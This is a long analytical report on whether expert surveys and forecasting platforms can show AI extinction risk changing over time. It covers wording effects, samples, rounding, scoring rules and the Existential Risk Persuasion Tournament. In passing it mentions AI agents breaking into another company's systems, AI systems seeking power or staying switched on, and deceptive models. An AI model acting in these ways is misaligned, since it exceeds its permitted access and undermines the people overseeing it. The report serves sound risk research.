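Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this toward the question about regulation, because Anthropic had already released both models. That question may therefore resolve as "no" for some time, even while governments do much of what the forecasters had in mind.

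### Why Wave 9 is a baseline

In Wave 9, the same experts gave both the 2% and 10% figures, for two different futures, at most one of which will happen. The gap between the figures shows how much more dangerous they think rapid progress would be, not whether either future has become more or less dangerous since 2025.

Wave 9 doesn't provide a total risk either, because the total depends on how likely each future is. If slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, a forecaster who accepts the medians should put the total risk by 2100 at 4% if she gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and at 8% if she gives it a 75% chance.

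LEAP has asked about progress scenarios before, but in a form that doesn't supply these weights. The institute corrected its report after a reader's criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement. The corrected version states that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would judge AI in 2030 to be closest to the rapid scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be quite sure that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of their colleagues to call it rapid.

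The figures will become far more useful if the institute asks the same people again. A fall in the rapid column from 10% to 7% would then be evidence that safety is gaining, of a kind that none of the series now provides. The institute would have to keep its descriptions of slow and rapid progress the same and, as it did in Wave 8, report separately on the people who answered both times.

The three end dates are not equally good for this. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the 1% estimate for 2030 would drop to about 0.8% within a year just because the date was closer, while the estimate for 2100 would hardly move. "Rapid progress by 2030" will also change meaning as 2030 approaches. In 2026 it left several years to prepare, but by 2029 it would describe an abrupt leap or progress that was nearly complete.

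The institute had already asked a different group of people about AI catastrophes on this scale in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It announced that the wave after Wave 9 would be about the benefits of AI.

### Surveys of particular groups

Leaders in AI safety and related fields gave much higher figures when the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees in February 2026. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033. The risk question, as published, isn't limited to AI, so part of the 25% may reflect other dangers.

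People who spend their careers on preventing extinction usually think it is fairly likely, so the summit figure mostly reflects who attends. Their estimate may still be well informed, because they have probably thought about the question for longer than most people who publish machine-learning papers. A single round can't show whether the estimate is changing. If the organisers put the same question to a similar group every year, a fall from 25% would be informative, particularly because it would go against what attendees are used to believing.

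*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event at Harvard University where the audience answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts extinction question before the discussion began. Their mean answer was 50.5% and their median was between 40% and 60%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend and partly to the altered wording. Asking the audience again afterwards measures how persuasive the event was, because AI did not become more or less dangerous during it.

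The same caution applies to the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, because its three rounds together produced one estimate. That estimate is also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. The Delphi experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. LEAP's experts gave only about a 15% chance, by 2031, to an event with a threshold of just 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Delphi definition also covers some harms that LEAP's doesn't, such as grave damage to democracy, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Treating the two estimates as a series would show a large fall in risk that nobody had reported.

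The most recent survey was published more promptly than AI Impacts' late one, but its sample was small. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and the results were out within the month, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 30% considered it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third considered it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. AI Impacts found 34% in favour of a slower pace in 2024, but the two figures don't establish a rise, because the questions differ and, with 103 respondents, a gap of five or six points could easily be chance.

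### What each series can show about direction

| Series | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, extinction or disempowerment, 2023 and 2024 | Published AI researchers' estimate of total risk rose: clearly by the median, slightly by the mean | Whether AI of a given ability became more dangerous, or what researchers have thought since December 2024 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence, 2016 to 2024 | Researchers brought the expected date forward from 2061 to 2042 | Whether they expect the machines to be safe |
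| LEAP, impact on society by 2040, summer 2025 and spring 2026 | The same panelists came to expect a somewhat larger impact | Whether the impact will be good or bad |
| LEAP Wave 9, mid-2026 | How much more dangerous experts think rapid progress would be, and starting values for later waves | Any direction until the institute repeats the questions |
| Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Which risks experts considered most serious, and how much they expected protections to help | Any direction, since the three rounds make up one estimate |
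| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | How worried one group of safety leaders was | Any direction, or the opinion of AI researchers in general |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | What about a hundred researchers thought soon after the summer's incidents | Any direction, or a probability of catastrophe |

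## How wording, samples and events distort the survey figures

AI researchers' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024. The rise might be evidence that the danger has grown, but an average can also change when nobody has changed their mind. A change is evidence about the danger only if it is larger than the survey's errors could produce.

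### How far chance can move an average

Each round of a survey reaches only some of the researchers in the field, and a different draw would give a slightly different average. When two rounds use separate samples, the difference between their averages has a 95% margin of

margin = 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where n is the number of answers in each round and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. If opinion stayed the same, the measured difference would fall within this margin about 95% of the time.

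For 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 1,321 answers with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. For 2024, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 1,489 answers to three versions of the question combined. If half of the 2024 answers were to the general version, as in 2023, and they varied as much as the 2023 answers, the margin of error on the rise is about 2.1 points, the same size as the rise. Pooling all three versions in both years gives a rise of about 1.6 points with a margin of error of 1.5. The increase is barely distinguishable from chance, even before allowing for any other error.

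### Three versions of one question

AI Impacts gave different versions of its extinction question to random groups of respondents, so the answers show how much the wording matters.

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 2022 mean and median | 2023 mean and median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7%, 5% | 16.2%, 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 20.5%, 10% | 19.4%, 10% |
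| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 14.4%, 5% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents gave it a higher probability in both years. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points, more than chance would explain and more than the whole rise over the following 14 months. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to picture.

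Wording has little effect on comparisons between years if it stays the same. Both versions of the question that AI Impacts used in 2022 gave similar results in 2023, when one mean rose by half a percentage point and the other fell by about one.

Answers were less stable on a fourth question, which asked respondents to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, including "extremely bad" ones such as human extinction. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving them at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Someone who had followed only this question would have reported a large drop in risk. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, so noise could hide a fall of two or three points in its results, but probably not a fall of five.

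Questions about dates are just as sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asks half its respondents how likely a milestone is within a given number of years, and the other half how many years it will take to reach a given probability. In 2023 the first group's answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight, which keeps results comparable between years but doesn't show which format is right. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years, so the question format didn't cause the shift towards earlier dates.

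Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects more broadly that framing questions around extinction promotes the idea. AI Impacts answers a related complaint by pointing out that it asks half of its respondents about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction even as an example. It concedes that nobody knows exactly what respondents have in mind. Some wrote in risks other than extinction, so shortening the result to "the risk of extinction" can mislead.

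### One in how many

The largest wording effect comes from a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports that their estimates were lower by a factor of 750,000, which agrees with AI Impacts' description of nearly six orders of magnitude. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into 1 in 15 million.

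The examples and the answer format changed together, so either could have caused the drop. Reading about lightning puts a tiny number in respondents' minds, and an empty percentage box may lead them to think only of whole numbers.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that her respondents' 5% really stands for a minuscule probability. She argues that a person who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be rounded versions of one in a million. She would also expect further thought to lower the estimates if the experiment had revealed people's real beliefs, but people who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher ones. Her first two points are convincing. The third is weaker, because people who worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about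 it.

Karger leaves open whether the low answers are right. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the published figures could be too high or too low.

A consistent bias of this kind would not affect proportional changes. But a survey that switched from percentages to odds between rounds could show estimated risk falling by more than 99.999% even if nobody had changed their view of AI.

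### When a summary changes the question

Errors can also enter after people have answered. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the closest match to reality in December 2030, but it first reported the average answers as probabilities, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

The summary treated a share of votes as a probability and also left out that panelists would be choosing the closest match. The closest match may still be a poor one, so panelists might vote for the rapid scenario even if much of it hadn't happened. The institute has since corrected the wording, and a forum writer known as titotal published a full explanation of the error. The question itself is sensible because no official will announce in 2030 which scenario came true, and the panel's vote gives the institute something to score.

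The mistake affects calculations of total risk. Suppose a forecaster accepts LEAP's later estimates of a 2% risk by 2100 with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and considers no other scenario. Using 23% as the probability of rapid progress gives a total of 3.8%. If the experts really thought rapid progress had a 5% chance, the total would be 2.4%.

Newspaper wording can also distort a single estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's estimate as a more than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. In the summary above the article, the period is "this decade", and the headline has no date. Only about four years remain before 2031, so applying the same probability to "this decade" more than doubles the implied risk per year.

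### Who answers

Until 2023 AI Impacts invited researchers from only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to its surveys. That year it added three more conferences and a journal. If the newcomers had been more worried than the rest, the average would have risen without anyone changing their mind. So AI Impacts looked separately at the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences. Where it checked, their opinions were very similar to everyone else's.

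A harder problem is that most people don't reply. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. If worried researchers are more willing to answer, the survey will overstate how worried the field is. AI Impacts took several precautions and ran several checks on the 2023 round:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents could receive $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part.
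- About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if everyone who left or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.
- Only 10.3% said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs, so committed safety researchers can't have been a large part of the sample.
- Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%.
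- Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk.

The strongest evidence here is the 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the subject, which would be very hard to get if the headline figure came from activists filling in the survey. It is weaker evidence about the mean, which a few very worried people can raise. AI Impacts itself says that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate.

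The makeup of the sample matters for the trend mainly if it changed between surveys. Suppose the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest gave an average estimate of 30% in 2023 (an invented figure), which would mean everyone else averaged 14.6%. If no one's opinion changed, that group would have had to grow to about 24% of the sample to raise the overall mean by 2.1 points. That seems unlikely, even with a lower response rate. But a smaller shift in the mix could explain part of the rise, and the rest would then be small enough to be due to chance.

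According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey said that staff at the companies building the most advanced AI were probably under-represented in 2024, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. If this continues, each round will miss more of them. It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the estimate. Some of the most alarming warnings of September 2026 came from Anthropic staff, but people who stay at such companies may be less worried than the few who speak out.

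### Familiarity with safety ideas

The results of an expert survey can also change because the experts learn about the subject. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

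Of these experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some aims, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

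A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature, but worried people may read more of it. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, most of them from an AI safety fellowship. They know the terms and worry about the risks, so their answers alone may account for part of the correlation.

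If Field is right about the cause, estimates will rise as safety ideas spread among AI researchers, even if AI becomes no more dangerous.

### Round numbers and the jumping median

Rounding probably explains why the median doubled between 2023 and 2024 while the mean rose only slightly. Even the quartiles of the December 2024 answers were round numbers, 1%, 10% and 25%, as Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Rounding can also hide a large change, as three invented surveys of the same hundred people show:

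| Answer | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| 10% | 17 | 19 | 2 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 27 |
| 30% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Median** | **5%** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Mean** | **16.8%** | **16.9%** | **18.6%** |

A newspaper following the median would report a trivial change in these surveys and miss an important one. Between the first and second surveys, two people move from 5% to 10%, which doubles the median but raises the mean by only a tenth of a point. Then 17 people move from 10% to 20%, and the median doesn't change.

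The real 2024 figures were close to such a boundary. The share of researchers giving 10% or more was 51%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so another sample of the same researchers could easily have put the share below half and the median below 10%. The loss-of-control question in 2023 was about as close, with 51.4% giving 10% or more. The doubling of the median from 5% to 10%, the most quotable result in the series, is therefore among the least reliable.

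### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes about why advanced AI might cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience had the last 13 minutes. The two men surveyed the audience of about 180 people before and after the event, and matched the answers of 89 who completed both surveys.

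The question was close to AI Impacts' general one, but people had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The median moved up a whole range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which is another example of the rounding problem.

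| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The mean rose three times as far in a single evening as AI Impacts' mean did in 14 months. The audience may have learned good arguments that justified the change. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares did not measure whether the change lasted.

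The shift would probably be smaller in surveys of AI researchers, who know more about the subject than most newcomers and usually answer alone. Field gave each of his experts one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. This fits the Harvard result, where people who already knew the arguments shifted least.

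News reaches far more people than a lecture does, and it may reach all of them in the same week. A survey sent after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 might well have found more concern than the same survey a month earlier. Some of the increase might be justified, since that month's coverage also described how hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Researchers could separate a brief reaction from a lasting change by sending invitations on random dates over several months and checking whether concern returns to its earlier level after a big story.

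### Which errors cancel

Survey errors cancel out when surveys are compared over time, but only if the errors stay constant. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy still shows correctly whether someone has lost weight.

| Source of error | When a comparison over time removes it | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The words, the order of questions and the answer format all stay the same | Any of them changes, or people come to understand "advanced AI" differently |
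| Low-odds examples | Every round uses them or none does, and readers compare proportions | Readers compare changes in percentage points, or the format changes |
| People who don't reply | The same kinds of people stay away each time | The response rate falls unevenly, or some employers stop publishing |
| Familiarity with safety ideas | Respondents know as much as they did before | The ideas spread through the field |
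| Rounding | Readers use the mean, where most of it averages out | Readers use the median |
| News and events | Rarely, since each round follows different news | Most of the time |

Asking the same people each time removes most of the error from a changing sample. In one Forecasting Research Institute project, a group worried about AI put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. A panel of 10 people from the first group and 90 from the second would have a mean of 2.6%. Replacing five sceptics with five worried people would raise it to 3.8%, even if nobody changed their mind. But people drop out of fixed panels. At Harvard, 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey could not be matched to a second one an hour later. Panelists may also remember their old answers and stick to them.

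The wording should stay fixed as well, even if someone thinks of a better question. The new question can run alongside the old one for a round or two to show how far apart the answers are. It also helps to give random halves of the panel different formats in every round, such as percentages and "1 in X". If both halves report a similar proportional fall, the format probably didn't cause it. The method of analysis needs the same care, because changing it can also move the figures. AI Impacts' 2022 forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 to 2060 because its researchers later improved their code and data cleaning.

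Every published change should come with its margin of error. If answers vary as widely as they did in 2023, a survey that draws a separate sample each round would need about 4,100 answers per round to reduce that margin to one percentage point. If the same people answered both times and their two answers correlated at 0.8, about 800 people would be enough.

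## Forecasting questions that cannot be checked in time

Forecasting platforms seem faster and cheaper than surveying 800 people every year with the same wording, because they already publish risk estimates that can change on any day. On Metaculus, one of the largest, anyone can enter a probability on a question and revise it at any time. The site shows the median forecast, giving recent forecasts more weight, and scores everyone once the outcome is clear. Forecasters can therefore soon learn how accurate they were about next month's inflation, but never about the end of humanity.

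### Catastrophe questions on Metaculus

Metaculus users have been forecasting global catastrophe since October 2018, when Tamay (2018) posted *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, which asks about a fall of that size within any five-year period. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the forecast on what seems to be this question rose from 30% in the summer of 2022 to 38% in July 2023. Metaculus showed 35% in both December 2024 and August 2025, by which time 398 people had taken part.

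A companion question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. Metaculus users put this at 30% in October 2024, 28% in August 2025 and 25% in June 2026. Multiplying the two questions' August 2025 figures gives about a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100.

AI's share fell while AI systems became far more capable. This could mean that safety is gaining, or only that people grew more afraid of something else. If the chance of any catastrophe had risen from 35% to 42% as AI's share fell from 30% to 25%, the risk from AI would have stayed at 10.5%.

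The forecasters also change. Another question in the series asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the population by 95% or more. On Metaculus, the median forecast was 57% in December 2024, with 230 forecasters, and 30% in September 2025, with 309. The median could have fallen this far without anyone changing their mind. If a third of the original 230 had said 30% or less, and all 79 newcomers did too, the new median would be about 30%. Over the same period, the risk of AI wiping out 95% of humanity, calculated by multiplying the forecasts for the three questions, halved from about 6% to 3%.

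Forecasts on the same site can be hard to reconcile. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compared Metaculus' 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100 with the 12.16% chance of losing more than 95% of humanity implied by other Metaculus questions. Both could be right, but only if about one in 40 such disasters killed everyone. A discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* suggests a simpler explanation, that different people answer each question. By November 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* had risen to 1%, more than triple the earlier figure but less than one percentage point higher.

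A newer question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), covers the period just after artificial general intelligence arrives. It comes closer to measuring risk at a given level of capability, which would best show whether safety is gaining. In October 2025, the forecast from 142 people was 2%. However, the forecast could stay at 2% while safety improves if forecasters had already expected the improvement.

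### Why nobody gains by being right about extinction

A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the true probability is q expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p = q, so the forecaster does best by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. If the event is human extinction, though, nobody will be alive to receive the score in the first term. Only (1 − q)p² remains, and it is lowest when p = 0. A forecaster who cares only about their score should therefore answer zero, however likely they think extinction is.

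Most forecasters would live to see their scores after a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, but they would have more urgent concerns.

Interest rates also affect the price of bets made with real money. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 in 2100 if humanity still exists. At 4% interest, savings would grow about eighteenfold by then, so a buyer certain of survival should pay no more than 5.5 cents. Even if the ticket paid out in five years, it would be worth only 82 cents to that buyer, and someone who read the price as a probability would infer an 18% risk of extinction. An exchange could solve this by paying interest on stakes, but it still couldn't pay people who had bet on extinction if it happened. Traders on Manifold's play-money market *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* discussed how anyone could collect on such a bet. One possibility was that every human had been uploaded to a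 computer, so the biological species would be extinct but the winners could still claim.

Someone worried about extinction can bet on it by taking the winnings in advance. A sceptic pays them $100 now and gets back a larger sum in ten years if the world is still here. A borrower who sees a 10% chance of extinction in that time should be willing to repay about 11% more than on an ordinary loan. That adds roughly 1% a year to the interest, which a lender might well charge anyway for the risk of default, so the terms would be weak evidence of what either side believed.

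### What quiet years can teach

If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of getting through five years without one is 0.99⁵, or 0.951. At 0.1% a year, it is 0.995. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore almost equally likely at either rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally plausible would then give the higher one a probability of 0.951 ÷ (0.951 + 0.995), or 48.9%. It would take about 77 years without a catastrophe to make the lower rate twice as plausible as the higher one, and about 254 to make it ten times as plausible.

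A few years of survival would provide almost no evidence of even a tenfold change in the annual danger. If most of the danger comes when superintelligence arrives, surviving the years before then provides even less evidence about how dangerous superintelligence will be.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious attempt to get good forecasts on such questions began in the summer of 2022. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, helped design it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the proposal behind it, called for continuing to hold people accountable for short-term accuracy while trying new ways to advance long-term debates that tend to stall.

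From June to October, 169 people forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, along with many shorter-term developments. They worked alone at first and then in teams, writing out their reasons and trying to persuade one another. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. A companion post by Rose Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it also lists 88 superforecasters who answered the questions on AI, so Williams must be right.

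The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks*. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The two groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI:

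| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

LEAP used the same threshold for catastrophe in 2026, and its experts gave medians of 2% by 2100 with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. Both are below the 12% from 2022, but the difference more likely comes from the choice of experts than from safety gaining on AI capabilities, which advanced greatly in those four years. LEAP's panel is much broader than the group of 30 AI specialists who produced the 12%. About 42% of all the experts in their tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading danger.

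### Why the two sides did not converge

Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing clues methodically. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their existing views, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI fit this description, since they made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

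Participants also blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the debate was spread too thinly over dozens of questions. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype. Another participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details and had to rely on their own notes. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

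A better format might have helped, but news had little effect. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war, so part of any AI estimate may reflect how dangerous a person thinks the world is in general. This is less of a problem for tracking changes if the same people answer every year, because their general pessimism presumably stays about the same.

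### What the short-term questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, published that September, reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy further.

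The individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

AI was an exception, because it moved much faster than nearly everyone expected:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
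|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecasts of technological progress were not always better than the superforecasters'. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

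The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are only a limited reason to dismiss their low estimates of the danger, because their expectation of slow progress explains only part of the gap between them and the AI experts. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median was 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption therefore reduced the ratio between the two groups only from about nine to six. Most of the disagreement was about what happens once such AI exists, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

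Accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of any long-term risk, so it did not show, as the institute had hoped it would, whose long-term estimates to trust. This was a weak test, since the participants were nearly all good forecasters and the questions came from several unrelated fields, but it is the best direct evidence available. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

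### Rewarding predictions of other people's forecasts

For questions about the years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they scored points for the accuracy of those predictions. The organisers could calculate the scores within weeks. The idea is that a capable group will tend towards the truth, so the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

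Hadshar reports that the top-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for all the AI experts. The lower estimates deserve more weight if skill at this task carries over to forecasts about the distant future. Some evidence links this skill to accuracy over short periods, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades.

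The superforecasters may have done well at reciprocal scoring simply because they knew each other's opinions. They form a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, and they were better than the experts at predicting superforecasters but no better at predicting experts.

Reciprocal scoring is especially awkward for tracking risk over time. Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a widely used safety method and now puts the risk at 15%, but she knows the rest of the panel hasn't heard about it and will say 3%. To score well, she should answer 3% instead of giving her own estimate. The method can reward thinking hard about evidence that everyone has, but it doesn't reward reporting new evidence early, which is the panel's most important job in a yearly measure of risk.

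### Early signs that would change people's minds

Another approach is to ask about earlier events that bear on the final outcome. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it happened and if it didn't.

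A question is informative if its answer is likely to change people's estimates a lot. A question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen is not very informative. The forecaster who was waiting for the study of deceptive models expected it to remove 0.01 of her 0.09 uncertainty, so it was about 11% as informative to her as being told whether the catastrophe will happen. McCaslin and colleagues scored their questions on a similar scale, as a percentage of the greatest possible value.

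| Question | Value to the superforecasters |
|---|---|
| By 2050, does AI cause deaths on a large scale, followed by an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| By 2030, do AI systems shut many people in some country out of their money, votes, housing or internet access? | 3.55% |
| Does revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | 1.68% |
| By 2050, do developers have to disable an AI, at a cost of over $5 million, because it sought power? | 1.59% |
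| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms | 0.28% |

For events due by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But even the best of them would leave more than 96% of the uncertainty in place. The most informative question for any date is about a disaster that would already have killed a great many people, so it would give a late warning.

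The scores come from quick judgements by eight fairly sceptical people, so they might differ with a larger panel. The experts, whose average estimate of the chance of extinction was 17%, cared more about whether researchers had managed to align advanced AI. A panel using these questions would need to include some that matter to each side, then check in 2030 whether people had revised their estimates as they said they would.

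The extinction question from the study also appeared on Metaculus, as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. In an early copy of the page, the median of 44 forecasts was 1% and the mean was 19.1%. By October 2025, the median was 2%, from 76 people. With so few forecasters and such a wide spread, we can't learn much from whether the median changes or stays the same.

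### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The two sides in the tournament may have disagreed because they had not talked for long enough. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and over video, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

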